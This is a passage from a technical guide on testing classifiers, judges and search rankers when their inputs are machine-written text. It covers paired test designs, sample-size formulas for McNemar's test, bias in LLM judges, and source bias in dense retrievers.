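| Items: site, onset and character of the complaint | 1.12 | 1.01–1.22 |
| Items: examination findings and measurements | 0.80 | 0.69–0.92 |
| Items: diagnoses | 0.97 | 0.84–1.14 |
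| Items: plan | 1.18 | 1.08–1.29 |

The plan grew by 57% in length but only 18% in recorded items, so each item took up about a third more words. Recorded items fell by 20% in the "symptoms and measurements" category, which includes physical examination, pulse and temperature. Doctors often did not say these findings aloud, so the scribe could not record them. The doctors reviewed and corrected the drafts, but the final notes still contained fewer findings. A component that looks for a fever in the note would therefore have less information to use, even though the note is longer.

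The study compared different consultations before and after the change, with volunteer doctors and only a few days of observation for each. One researcher, who knew which period each note came from, counted the items, and nobody checked the notes against a record of the consultations.

A much larger American study, *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern in length across 20,302 notes from annual check-ups. Notes averaged 13,629 characters with AI scribes, 16,252 with human scribes, and 7,932 when doctors wrote them without a scribe during the same period. Extra length is therefore not unique to machine-written notes, and may come from having a scribe, human or AI, document the conversation in full.

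Castro and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the psychiatric symptoms documented in each note. Notes from AI scribes scored highest in all six categories, although patients in every group had the same average score of 1.2 on a depression questionnaire. AI scribes may have recorded more of what patients said, or their writing style may have raised GPT-4o's scores. Length alone can't explain the difference, because the human scribes' notes were longer and scored lower. The researchers matched patients on age, sex, race and earlier depression diagnoses, but had no data on the doctors, who may have differed in their habits or willingness to use a scribe.

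Comparing AI and clinician notes for the same appointment removes many confounders. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared them for 18 appointments. The AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40 for quality and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate, though 18 pairs are too few to establish a small difference. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes and also found notes of good to excellent quality, with persistent omissions.

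The notes in use often mix machine-generated and human text. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words to drafts with a median length of 168 words, and usually deleted nothing. If the system stores both the draft and the final note, a developer can measure what the model contributed and what the doctor changed.

### Spread

A developer can measure the spread of texts from one source by computing the average distance between pairs of their embeddings. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average distance of 0.30 between machine texts, 0.47 between human texts and 1.60 between a machine text and a human one. The embedding model was trained to pull some texts together and push others apart, which may exaggerate the gap. In a second collection, which included texts altered to evade detection, the machine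 texts were still close together (0.19), but human texts were on average farther from each other (0.87) than from machine texts (0.79).

Gude and colleagues used two diversity measures from ecology, treating grammatical constructions as if they were species. If pᵢ is the share of constructions that belong to type i, then

Shannon index = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Simpson index = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

The Shannon and Simpson indices both rise as constructions become more evenly distributed. With four equally common types, the Shannon index is 1.39 and the Simpson index 0.75. If one type makes up 85% and the others 5% each, the indices fall to 0.59 and 0.27. The Shannon index gives more weight to rare types. Human news paragraphs had more varied grammar than any model's output. But for word types, which Gude and colleagues defined by how words behave in a sentence, the 2023 models were more varied than people, and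 the newer models were less varied than the 2023 ones. Prompting may explain part of this change, because the newer models received explicit instructions while the older ones continued a text.

Scores attached to machine-generated text can also vary less than human scores. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human scores for conference papers averaged 4.3 with a standard deviation of 1.9, while GPT's averaged 6.8 with a standard deviation of 1.0. The human scores came from many people with different standards, while the GPT scores came from a single model.

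If machine-generated texts are very similar, a component may get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, so 200 outputs from one prompt provide less evidence about its accuracy than 200 texts by different people. A test sample should cover all the prompts, topics and upstream models in use.

### The two-sample test

Separate measurements can miss a difference nobody thought to count. A two-sample test looks for any difference by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. For the complaints example, it could work as follows:

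1. Collect 600 human complaints and 600 machine-polished complaints from the same months and product lines, and label each with its source.
2. Set aside 200 of each for testing. If the collection includes two versions of the same complaint, keep them on the same side of the split so that the classifier can't exploit shared content.
3. Train a classifier on the remaining 800 to predict the source. Choose its settings without looking at the test texts.
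4. Measure its accuracy on the 400 test texts. If the sources do not differ, it should be right about half the time, with a standard error of 0.5/√400, or 2.5 percentage points.
5. Find out which features the classifier used.

An accuracy of 58% would be 3.2 standard errors above chance, and a classifier that was only guessing would score that high less than once in 1,000 tests. This calculation assumes that the test texts are independent. If they include human and machine versions of the same complaint, a safer method is to repeatedly swap the labels at random within pairs, retrain the classifier and count how often it does as well as with the real labels.

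A classifier's accuracy also gives a lower bound on the size of the difference. The total variation distance between two sources, d, runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never produce the same text. With equal numbers of texts from each source, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + d)/2. An accuracy of 58% therefore implies that d is at least about 0.16, allowing for sampling error. The true value could be much larger, because a better classifier might be more accurate. An accuracy near 50% may only mean that the classifier was weak or had too few examples.

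Countable features make the last step easier. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* reports an odds ratio for each feature, where a value above 1 means that texts with more of that feature are more likely to be machine-written. Punctuation and grammatical relations such as adverbial clauses had the most influence. A developer can also remove one group of features, such as formatting, retrain the classifier and see how far its accuracy drops. This often exposes faults in the collection. For example, if the company's summariser ends every note with the same line, the classifier may have learned to recognise only that line.

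To interpret a classifier's accuracy at separating human from machine text, the developer can run a control test on two human samples, such as complaints from different months. If the classifier separates the two human samples with 65% accuracy, then 68% accuracy at separating human from machine text is weak evidence that machine authorship matters.

The test can also compare two upstream models. Geng and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of several models had rewritten an abstract. Accuracy ranged from 76.9% to 95.3% for an older set of models and from 63.0% to 90.4% for a newer set. These are the best results across several training settings, and selecting the best tends to overstate accuracy on new texts.

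### Why easy separation does not prove failure

The classifier in a two-sample test can use any difference between human and machine text, including ones that the component ignores. Suppose all machine-polished complaints contain curly apostrophes and all human ones contain straight apostrophes. The classifier will reach 100% accuracy, but if the urgency ranker removes punctuation before ranking a complaint, the apostrophes won't affect its ranking. In *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, a classifier of spatial descriptions trained on human fiction still worked well enough on most AI-written stories.

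Under covariate shift, a component's error rates on human and machine-generated text can differ by at most d, the total variation distance between the two input distributions. When d is 0.9, the error rates could differ by anywhere from 0 to 90 percentage points. Only a d near zero would guarantee similar performance, and a two-sample test can't establish that because it only shows that d is at least a certain size.

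A small difference can also be harmful. Omitting a temperature from a long medical note changes only a few characters, so it may barely affect a classifier that relies on overall style, but a component that flags fevers would miss the patient's fever.

The developer can find out which differences matter by checking whether the component reacts to them in human text. If longer human complaints receive higher urgency scores than shorter ones that people judged equally urgent, the ranker will probably overrate the longer notes that a summariser writes. If length doesn't affect the score, the developer can test the next feature that differs between human and machine text.

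## Testing a component on matched human and machine inputs

A paired test gives a component human and machine versions of the same item and compares the results item by item. Suppose a company has a classifier that labels customer complaints as urgent or routine, and trained and tested it on complaints in customers' own words. The company now plans to add a language model that will summarise each complaint before the classifier receives it. Running the classifier on both versions of each complaint keeps the customer and the problem the same.

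### The four arms

A summary differs from the original complaint in wording, length and content, so comparing the two can show that errors increased but not why. The company can find out why by testing two more versions. Each version is an arm of the test. The table gives an invented miss rate for each arm. The miss rate is the share of urgent complaints that the classifier labels routine.

| Arm | How the company gets the text | Miss rate |
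|---|---|---|
| Original | The customer wrote it | 8% |
| Rephrased control | A model rewrites the complaint, keeping every fact and roughly the same length | 9% |
| Shortened human text | An employee deletes sentences from the complaint until it is as short as the summary | 13% |
| Summary | The summariser produces it, exactly as it will in service | 15% |

The miss rate is 7 points higher on summaries than on originals, and this total is the relevant figure for deciding whether to install the summariser. The other arms help explain it. The rephrased control has the original's facts and length but a model's wording, so wording alone adds about 1 point. The shortened text keeps the customer's wording but loses some content, which adds 5 points. The summary is as short as the shortened text, so the remaining 2 points come from the model's wording or its choice of facts. This division is rough,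 because wording may matter more in a short text than in a long one. Still, this company would probably reduce misses more by making the summaries longer than by changing their style.

The employee who shortens the complaints should not know their labels or see the summaries. Someone who knows that a gas leak made a complaint urgent will keep the gas leak in the shortened version. Cutting every complaint off at a fixed length is easier, but it removes whatever the customer put at the end. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) used a similar set of arms on hospital records, including a rephrased control and copied human text of matched length, in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*.

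### Choosing generators and prompts

The summaries in the test should come from the real service, with the same model version, prompt and settings that will be used on customers' complaints. If the company plans to use two summarisers, it should test both and report the results separately.

The rephrased control has no real service to copy, so its prompts should vary. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, tested 11 models that decide whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supports a claim. They had another model rewrite the claims for five purposes, such as fixing the grammar or making the tone more cautious. They wrote five prompts for each purpose and randomly assigned one to each claim, which required no more rewrites than using a single prompt. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) lists ordinary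 prompts that a developer could use, including requests for clarity, fluency and polish. Its prompt for conciseness would not suit the control, which has to keep the original's length.

More than one model should write the control. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) used three models and three prompts of increasing strength to rewrite scientific abstracts, and no classifier received text that its own base model had rewritten. The company could apply the same exclusion to the control, but the summary arm has to match the real service, even if the summariser and the classifier share a base model.

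Wu and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a second rewriter. Cautious wording had about the same effects as before. But an effect of prompting for claims that would impress reviewers, seen on claims that the evidence contradicted, almost disappeared. The check covered only one of the 11 models, but it shows that a result can depend on the rewriter.

The originals also have to be written by humans. Some of the claims in Wu and colleagues' test came from papers published after language models became popular, and the researchers point out that the effects could have looked smaller if a model had already polished those claims. The company could use complaints written before ChatGPT's release, but only for products it still sells.

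### Checking that the meaning survived

The rephrased control isolates wording only if the content stayed the same. Four researchers from Wu and colleagues' team compared 282 rewritten claims with the originals and judged 81.8% of them consistent in meaning. This fell to 74.5% for the prompts about impressing reviewers and rose to 90.0% for claims where the model had only inserted one decorative word. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.25. Kappa tends to be low when most items get the same answer, and a measure less affected by this gave 0.71. The researchers agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon but often disagreed about which claims had changed.

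A common change was to add a hedge before a number, turning "30%" into "roughly 30%". Paraphrases can also sound unnatural. Annotators for *Say It Another Way* (2025) found that a model had changed "the family with young kids" to "the family alongside young kids".

In the complaints test, two employees could compare each rewrite with its original, looking for changes to anything that affects urgency, such as injuries, dates and expressions of doubt. They should not know which model wrote which version. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used this method, showing two raters 40 abstracts beside rewrites by two models, with the models' names hidden and their order randomised. The company can replace a rewrite that fails the check, but it should never replace a bad summary, because the classifier will also receive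 bad summaries in use.

### When to judge the label again

A customer writes three paragraphs about a late refund for a heater and mentions at the end that the heater smells of burning. Human labelers mark the original message urgent. The classifier receives only a machine-generated summary, "Customer requests a refund for a heater", and labels it routine, which is correct for the summary but wrong for the original message.

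To distinguish these two, each summary needs two labels. The case label comes from the full original and describes what the customer needs. The text label comes from people who see only the summary and apply the same guidelines.

| Case label | Text label | Classifier's label | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Urgent | Routine | The classifier misjudged a summary that contained the danger |
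| Urgent | Routine | Routine | The summariser dropped the danger |
| Urgent | Routine | Urgent | The classifier was right by luck or used a clue that people overlooked |
| Routine | Urgent | Urgent | The summariser invented or exaggerated a danger |

The company should calculate error rates from the case labels, since a customer with a burning heater is in danger even if the summary leaves that out. It can use the text labels to tell whether to repair the summariser or the classifier. To save money, it can collect text labels only for the summaries that the classifier got wrong and a random sample of the rest.

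A toxicity filter judges the text it receives, so if a machine rewrite removes an insult, the original's label is wrong for the rewrite. A developer testing such a filter needs a new label for every machine version whose meaning could have changed.

### Who should judge

People should label the texts where the company can afford it, with at least two judging each text. Nobody should judge two versions of the same complaint, because someone who remembers the original may fill in what the summary left out.

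A language model is a cheaper judge, but one from the same model family as the classifier can make the classifier look better than it is. If the company built its classifier on a Qwen model and uses another Qwen model as the judge, both may misread the same summaries in the same way. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of summaries and the judge makes the same mistake on two fifths of those. If the judge is right about everything else, the measured error rate is 6%.

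A judge may also favour text from its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families choose between pairs of answers. A judge might prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared different judges' choices on the same answers. On average, the judge from a given family favoured that family's answers by 6.7 percentage points more than the other three judges did. No judge rated its own answers. Answers from the same family were also more predictable to the judge, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though the researchers don't claim that predictability causes the preference.

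Other results are mostly similar. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), most judges favoured related models more than either people or a set of unrelated judges did. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models judging medical answers ranked their own higher than outside judges did, and that hiding who wrote each answer made little difference. But *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a Gemma judge and a Llama judge had only small preferences for their own families (3.8 and 2.6 points), and that a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were. These studies asked judges to compare answers, so they apply most directly to a judge that decides whether a summary is faithful or well written. For a judge that labels urgency, shared mistakes are probably the bigger worry.

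The safest model judge comes from a different model family than both the classifier and the summariser. The company should still check it against human labels in each arm separately. In Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, a model judge disagreed with human labels on 6.2% to 28.9% of texts, depending on which model had written them.

A judge can also react to features that a summary removes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that Claude Haiku flagged 12% of non-toxic comments containing no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Complaints often address the company as "you", while summaries usually describe the customer in the third person. A model judge with a similar bias when rating urgency would label a complaint and its summary differently even if they contained the same facts.

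### Measuring run-to-run noise first

Some components give different answers to identical inputs. Before comparing the arms, the company should send the same originals to the classifier twice and measure the share of decisions that change. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) calls this the re-send rate. A conventional classifier with fixed weights will usually have a rate of about zero, but a language model may not. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a model repeatedly chose between the same two answers, and its verdict varied in 0% to 46% of runs, depending on the question.

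A component can give the same decision every time an identical request is re-sent and still not be robust. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, an OpenAI model that chooses from a fixed list of options, always repeated its decision on an identical request, but Zhang and colleagues changed 23% of its classifications just by reversing the order of the options.

The summariser adds noise too. To measure it, the company can have the summariser process 200 complaints twice and give both sets of summaries to the classifier. If the classifier's decision differs between the two summaries for 4% of complaints, and between the original and a summary for 10%, noise explains some but not all of the changes. Subtracting 4 from 10 would not isolate the summariser's systematic effect, because random and systematic changes can affect the same complaints.

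All arms should also go through the classifier in the same period. When Yue and Vance had Haiku relabel a sample of comments in a later batch, 2.4% of its flags changed. They therefore compared edited comments with originals relabelled in the same batch, so that drift in the service would not be mistaken for an effect of the editing.

### What to measure

Error rates should be reported separately for each class. If one complaint in ten is urgent, a classifier that labels every complaint routine is 90% accurate but misses every urgent one. The company should therefore measure the miss rate (the share of urgent complaints labelled routine) and the false alarm rate (the share of routine complaints labelled urgent), and break them down by product and complaint length.

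The threshold shift shows whether a new threshold would fix the errors. Suppose the classifier labels a complaint urgent if it scores at least 0.60, which gives a miss rate of 8% and a false alarm rate of 10% on the originals. On summaries the miss rate is 15%, and lowering the threshold to 0.45 brings it back to 8%. If the false alarm rate is then 11%, the scores have mostly moved down together, and the new threshold solves most of the problem. If it is 30%, the scores no longer separate urgent from routine complaints well, and the company needs another remedy. The company should choose the new threshold using different complaints from those in the final test.

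Changing a model's threshold can leave its bias in place. Yue and Vance set the thresholds of seven language models so that each flagged only as many comments as human raters had called toxic. Among non-toxic comments, each model was still 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag those with at least four uses of words such as "you" as those with none.

Calibration matters if anyone treats the scores as probabilities. Of the complaints that score about 0.8, about 80% should be urgent. A developer can sort the scores into ranges, compare the average score in each range with the share of complaints that are actually urgent, and average the gaps:

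expected calibration error = Σ (nᵢ/n) × |urgent shareᵢ − average scoreᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of complaints in range i and n is the total. If the 100 summaries in a range have an average score of 0.8 but only 60 are urgent, the gap for that range is 0.2. If the test contains a larger share of urgent complaints than the real stream, the company has to weight the complaints to match the stream before applying the formula.

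The share of changed decisions can be high even if accuracy changes little. Zhang and colleagues rewrote tables in ways that kept all the information, such as shuffling the columns. Each model changed its decision on about a third of the rows under at least one rewrite. F1 scores changed by less than a point in some cases and by up to 7 points in others, because many of the changed decisions were on borderline rows, where the models were right about as often as wrong.

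Scores can also shift without changing many decisions. Most of the models in Wu and colleagues' experiment were about as accurate on rewritten claims as on the originals. But for all 11 models, cautious rewrites raised by 2 to 9 percentage points, on average, the probability of accepting claims that the evidence contradicted. Most of the models' probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so these shifts rarely moved one across the 0.5 threshold. The same shift would change more decisions in a classifier with many scores near its threshold, so the company should store the scores as well as the labels.

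The direction of the changes matters too. If 35 complaints move from urgent to routine and 35 move the other way, the summaries have made the classifier less consistent, whereas if 60 move to routine and 10 move to urgent, they have biased it. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports both patterns in language models that review papers. Rewriting a paper in a more confident tone mostly changed rejections to acceptances, while rewriting it in a native or non-native English style changed decisions about equally in both directions.

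Reading the changed cases can reveal the cause. The company should decide in advance which ones to read, for example the 30 with the largest change in score. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) chose 30 unstable cases by a fixed rule and hid the texts' origins, but used a program that compared only their structure, such as repeated sentences. A person needs to read the texts to notice a missing detail, such as a burning smell.

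### How many pairs

The classifier may be right on both versions of a complaint, wrong on both, or right on only one. Only the last kind, the discordant pairs, shows which version is harder. The number of pairs a test needs therefore depends on the share of discordant pairs, D, and on the smallest difference worth detecting, d:

n = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²))² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, so a test of two equally hard versions would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* used this formula to plan a comparison of two medical screening tools. With 10% of pairs discordant and a difference of 3 points,

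n = (1.96 × √0.10 + 0.84 × √0.0991)² / 0.03²
= (0.620 + 0.264)² / 0.0009
≈ 870

In a sample of 870 pairs with this difference, the classifier would get only the original right in about 57 pairs and only the summary right in about 30. If the company used separate complaints for the two versions, it would need about 1,770 of each, assuming accuracies of 90% and 87%. A slightly simpler formula in Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives 865 pairs. Kotawala also warns against adapting the output of a calculator for unpaired samples. A common shortcut is to multiply that output by one minus the correlation between the paired results, but with some popular calculators this gives about half the right number.

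To detect a 3-point rise in the miss rate, the company needs 870 pairs, all from urgent complaints. If one in ten complaints were urgent, a random sample would need about 8,700 complaints to include that many. Drawing extra urgent complaints from the archive takes less work. Two summaries of one complaint do not count as two pairs, because their results are not independent.

The shortened and rephrased arms can be smaller, since they are only used to explain the result. With 300 pairs, 10% of them discordant, a test can detect a difference of 2.8 × √(0.10/300), or about 5 percentage points, by the formula in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026).

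The required sample size depends heavily on D, which is unknown before the test. With D at 5%, a 3-point difference needs about 430 pairs, and at 15% it needs about 1,300. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*, show how to set the sample size during the test. The company runs a first batch, counts the discordant pairs without looking at which version did better, and uses the resulting estimate of D to set the final sample size. Because the count does not reveal the direction of the difference, the adjustment does not increase the risk of a false positive. A very small first batch gives a poor estimate of D and tends to make the final sample too large.

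McNemar's test, the standard test for this design, compares the numbers of the two kinds of discordant pair. The company should choose a variant of the test beforehand. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends the ordinary version or one called mid-p, because the exact conditional version has less power. The choice can determine whether a close result is significant. In Kotawala's example, the gap between two models on 10,042 questions had a p-value of 0.049 under the ordinary test and 0.054 under the exact one.

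### The pass rule

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the summaries are safe. Suppose that among 870 urgent complaints, the classifier gets only the original right in 50 pairs and only the summary right in 37. The miss rate is then 13/870, or 1.5 points, higher on the summaries. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the difference is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the rise, d ± 1.96 × √((D − d²)/n), runs from −0.6 to 3.6 points, so a company that can't accept a 3-point rise shouldn't accept this result. If the counts were 47 and 40, the rise would be 0.8 points and the interval would end at 2.9, just below the company's limit.

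If the summaries make no difference and 10% of pairs are discordant, a sample of 870 pairs has about an 80% chance of producing an interval that ends below 3 points. If both classes have to pass, the chance falls to about 64%. About 1,170 pairs in each class would raise it to about 81%, so the company uses that sample size.

It also has to write the rule before seeing any results, because afterwards it would be easy to find a reason to accept a 3.6. Awuni and colleagues divided their prompts into an exploratory and a confirmatory set before their analysis, and the company can do the same with its complaints, choosing the threshold on one set and applying the rule to the other. Its rule could read:

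1. The test uses 1,170 urgent and 1,170 routine complaints, drawn at random from those the company received this year and did not use to choose the threshold.
2. Two employees label each original, and a third settles disagreements. These case labels decide whether the classifier is right.
3. The classifier passes if the 95% confidence intervals for the increase in its miss rate and in its false alarm rate both end below 3 points.
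4. Every complaint counts. If the summariser returns an empty or unusable text, the classifier's label for that complaint counts as wrong.
5. If either interval reaches 3 points, the classifier continues to receive the original complaints.
6. A pass applies only to the summariser version, prompt and classifier threshold in the test.

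## Search rankers that index machine-written documents

A search index may contain text by both people and models, which the ranker has to put in one list. A ranker could find relevant passages equally well in either kind of text and still favour one kind when the index contains both. To test for this, researchers add a machine rewrite of every human passage to a collection and check which version ranks higher. Many rankers put the rewrite higher, and researchers disagree about why.

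### How a dense retriever learns to rank

A dense retriever is a neural network that turns each query and each passage into a vector, called an embedding. A passage's score is the dot product of its vector and the query's, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The search engine computes the passage vectors in advance, so when a query arrives it only needs to compute the query's vector and find the passages with the highest scores.

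Developers usually start from a pretrained language model such as BERT and train it on queries for which people have marked a relevant passage. Each example also needs passages that count as non-relevant. For a query q, a relevant passage d⁺ and a set of candidates dⱼ that includes d⁺, the usual loss is

loss = −ln( exp(s(q, d⁺)) / Σ exp(s(q, dⱼ)) )

where s is the score. If the relevant passage scores 3 and two others score 1 and 0, the fraction is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If the relevant passage scores 1 and the others 3 and 0, the fraction is 0.11 and the loss is 2.17. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, which raises the scores of relevant passages relative to the others.

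The non-relevant passages, or negatives, usually come from two places. In-batch negatives are passages that people marked as relevant to other queries in the same training batch. Hard negatives are passages that a search system ranks highly for the query but that nobody has marked as relevant. Training on hard negatives helps the retriever make finer distinctions, though some of these passages are in fact relevant. Many retrievers are trained on MS MARCO, a large public collection of search queries and passages with relevance labels.

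### Mixing human passages with model rewrites

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, named source bias and built the test that later studies follow. They used two collections that people wrote before language models became popular. SciFact has 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 test queries, and NQ320K has 109,739 Wikipedia passages and 7,830 test questions.

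Llama 2, an open model from Meta, rewrote every passage, and ChatGPT also rewrote those in SciFact. Each rewrite received the same relevance labels as its original, so nobody had to judge the rewrites. The Llama 2 rewrites typically kept about 80% of the words in a SciFact abstract and 60% of those in an NQ320K passage.

The retrievers did about equally well whether the index held only human text or only Llama 2 rewrites. ANCE and TAS-B were both trained on MS MARCO. ANCE put a relevant abstract first for 38.7% of SciFact queries with the human text and 41.0% with the rewrites, and TAS-B did so for 52.7% and 50.7%. When the index held both versions, the neural rankers tended to place the rewrites higher. This tendency was stronger in re-rankers, which reorder the top results of an earlier search.

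A ranker with source bias may still find relevant content, but it does harm by favoring machine-written versions over human-written ones. Human authors lose readers, which could affect what gets published, and Dai and colleagues warn that someone could exploit the preference to spread misinformation.

In *Cocktail*, Dai, Liu and colleagues extended the approach to 16 collections that mix human and machine text. The collections include web search, finance, biomedical research and Wikipedia, so researchers can check whether a preference holds across subjects.

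### Measuring the preference

The usual measure is based on NDCG, a score for ranked lists that gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, had ANCE rank the mixed SciFact collection, then calculated NDCG twice on the same ranking, once counting only relevant human passages as correct and once counting only relevant rewrites.

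When only the top result counted, ANCE scored 15.3 for human passages and 24.7 for rewrites. These scores are percentages of the 300 queries, so ANCE ranked a relevant human abstract first for 46 queries, a relevant rewrite first for 74, and an irrelevant passage first for the other 180. If ANCE had no preference between relevant versions, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

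Relative Delta turns the two scores into one number:

Relative Δ = (NDCG human − NDCG machine) / (average of the two) × 100%
= (15.3 − 24.7) / 20.0 × 100%
= −47.0%

A negative value means that the ranker prefers machine text. The formula that Xion and Nejdl print divides by the sum of the two scores, which would give −23.5% here, but they report −47.0%. They also report −117.2% for another retriever, and dividing by the sum cannot give a result below −100%. Their published values therefore use the average, and a developer who follows the printed formula will get results half as large.

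Relative Delta also depends on how many of the top results are counted. For ANCE on SciFact, it shrinks from −47.0% when only the first result counts to −14.2% over the top five, probably because both versions of a relevant abstract often make the top five.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, criticise measures of this kind for mixing up a passage's source with its relevance labels. In their example, human passages take six of the top ten places, including the first two, but those two have no relevance labels, and the relevance-based calculation favours machine text by 0.93 to 0.68.

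ΔNDSR@5 compares the shares of human and machine passages in the top five results. It gives place i in the list a weight of 1/log₂(1 + i), calculates each source's share of the total weight, and subtracts the machine share from the human share. If human passages take second and fourth place, their weights are 0.63 and 0.43 out of a total of 2.95, a share of 0.36. The machine share is 0.64, so ΔNDSR@5 is −0.28. Because irrelevant passages count as much as relevant ones, a developer should also use a measure that accounts for relevance.

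### Does the preference come from the architecture?

Some researchers have suggested that neural retrievers prefer machine text because they resemble the models that write it. The two usually have similar network designs, and both begin by learning to predict words in large amounts of text. If this resemblance fully explained the preference, all retrievers with the same design would have it.

Xion and Nejdl tested this by comparing the same retrievers at different stages of training. One was Contriever, which first learns to match pieces of raw text without relevance labels. The table gives its Relative Delta at first place after different kinds of further training.

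| Contriever's further training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| None | +19.9% | +17.7% |
| MS MARCO | −25.5% | −22.6% |
| Human version of the test collection | −16.5% | +96.4% |
| Machine rewrites of the test collection | −57.1% | −49.7% |

Contriever ranked human text higher before its MS MARCO training and machine text higher after it, although its architecture stayed the same. On SciFact, a relevant human abstract came first for 83 queries and a relevant machine rewrite for 68 before the training, and the counts were 72 and 93 afterwards. With so few queries, either split could be due to chance. The same reversal on NQ320K is much more convincing because that collection has 7,830 queries.

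Another retriever, E5, also didn't consistently rank one source higher before its training on labelled data. Its Relative Delta was −117.2% on SciFact and +51.0% on NQ320K. A shared architecture may contribute to source bias, but it doesn't determine which source a retriever ranks higher.

### Training on relevance labels

Huang and colleagues, whose 2026 study traced the bias partly to the training data, compared 13 retrievers on 14 of the Cocktail collections. Counting the combinations of retriever and collection in which ΔNDSR@5 was negative gives:

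| Training | Retrievers | Combinations favouring machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly relevance labels | ANCE, TAS-B, coCondenser, RetroMAE, DRAGON | 70 of 70 |
| A mixture of tasks | BGE, BCE, GTE, E5, M3E | 29 of 70 |
| No relevance labels | Contriever, E5 before further training, SimCSE | 16 of 42 |
| The last three after training on MS MARCO | Contriever, E5, SimCSE | 38 of 42 |

The preference in the first group was consistent but usually mild. Each retriever averaged between −0.099 and −0.115 across the collections, so machine passages held about 55% of the weight in the top five and human passages 45%. The strongest preference, −0.340, came from coCondenser on a COVID-19 collection.

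Ranking quality alone doesn't explain which rankers prefer machine-written text. SimCSE, which mostly preferred human text, was by far the worst at finding relevant passages. But E5 and DRAGON ranked equally well on Natural Questions, the Google collection behind NQ320K, with an NDCG of 0.790 over the top five results. E5 preferred human passages on that collection (+0.153), while DRAGON preferred rewrites (−0.099).

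The evidence on E5 conflicts, however. Xion and Nejdl found that the fully trained E5 preferred machine text on NQ320K, with a Relative Delta of −29.4% at first place and −9.0% over the top five. The results may differ because one measure counts all passages and the other only relevant ones, or because the versions of the collection differ. Developers should therefore be cautious about inferring a retriever's preference from a single published result.

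Huang and colleagues report that training on MS MARCO consistently shifted retrievers towards machine text, but in their data this happened in 34 of 42 combinations. In the other eight, the retriever already preferred machine text, and the training weakened that preference. For example, Contriever's ΔNDSR@5 on HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia, went from −0.273 to −0.004. MS MARCO training seems to pull retrievers towards a mild preference for machine text, whether they started out favouring it less or more than that.

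#### How labels could teach the preference

The training loss rewards anything that separates relevant passages from negatives, including surface artifacts. For a retriever with no limits on what it can learn, the best possible score is

s(q, d) = ln( p⁺(m | q) / p⁻(m | q) ) + ln( p⁺(a | q, m) / p⁻(a | q, m) ) + C(q)

Here m is the passage's meaning, a is its artifacts, p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities among relevant passages and negatives, and C(q) is the same for every passage. The second term disappears only if relevant passages and negatives with the same meaning have the same artifacts.

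Suppose that among passages with a given meaning, 60% of the relevant ones are fluent but only 40% of the negatives are. A fluent passage's score then rises by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, and a clumsy one's falls by the same amount. A fluent rewrite would score 0.81 higher than its clumsy original, even though they mean the same thing.

In MS MARCO, relevant passages have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Llama 2 rewrites have lower perplexity than their originals by just over a quarter of a standard deviation. The relevant passages probably come more often from edited text that answers a question directly, while the rest of the collection is more mixed.

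Huang and colleagues measured how retrievers' vectors for a passage move when a model rewrites it. The average direction was similar across the collections, and it partly matched the direction from negative to relevant passages in MS MARCO. Individual passages varied, and the vector of one from a fact-checking collection moved the opposite way.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained the same BERT retriever with different negatives. The average ΔNDSR@5 was −0.023 with only in-batch negatives, which are themselves relevant to some query, and −0.109 with only hard negatives from the whole collection. To test whether this gap arose because hard negatives are difficult, rather than because they are less polished, the researchers also mined hard negatives only from passages relevant to other queries, and the average was again −0.023. The gap therefore came from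 the pool of negatives, which developers can change with a small loss in ranking quality.

#### Length

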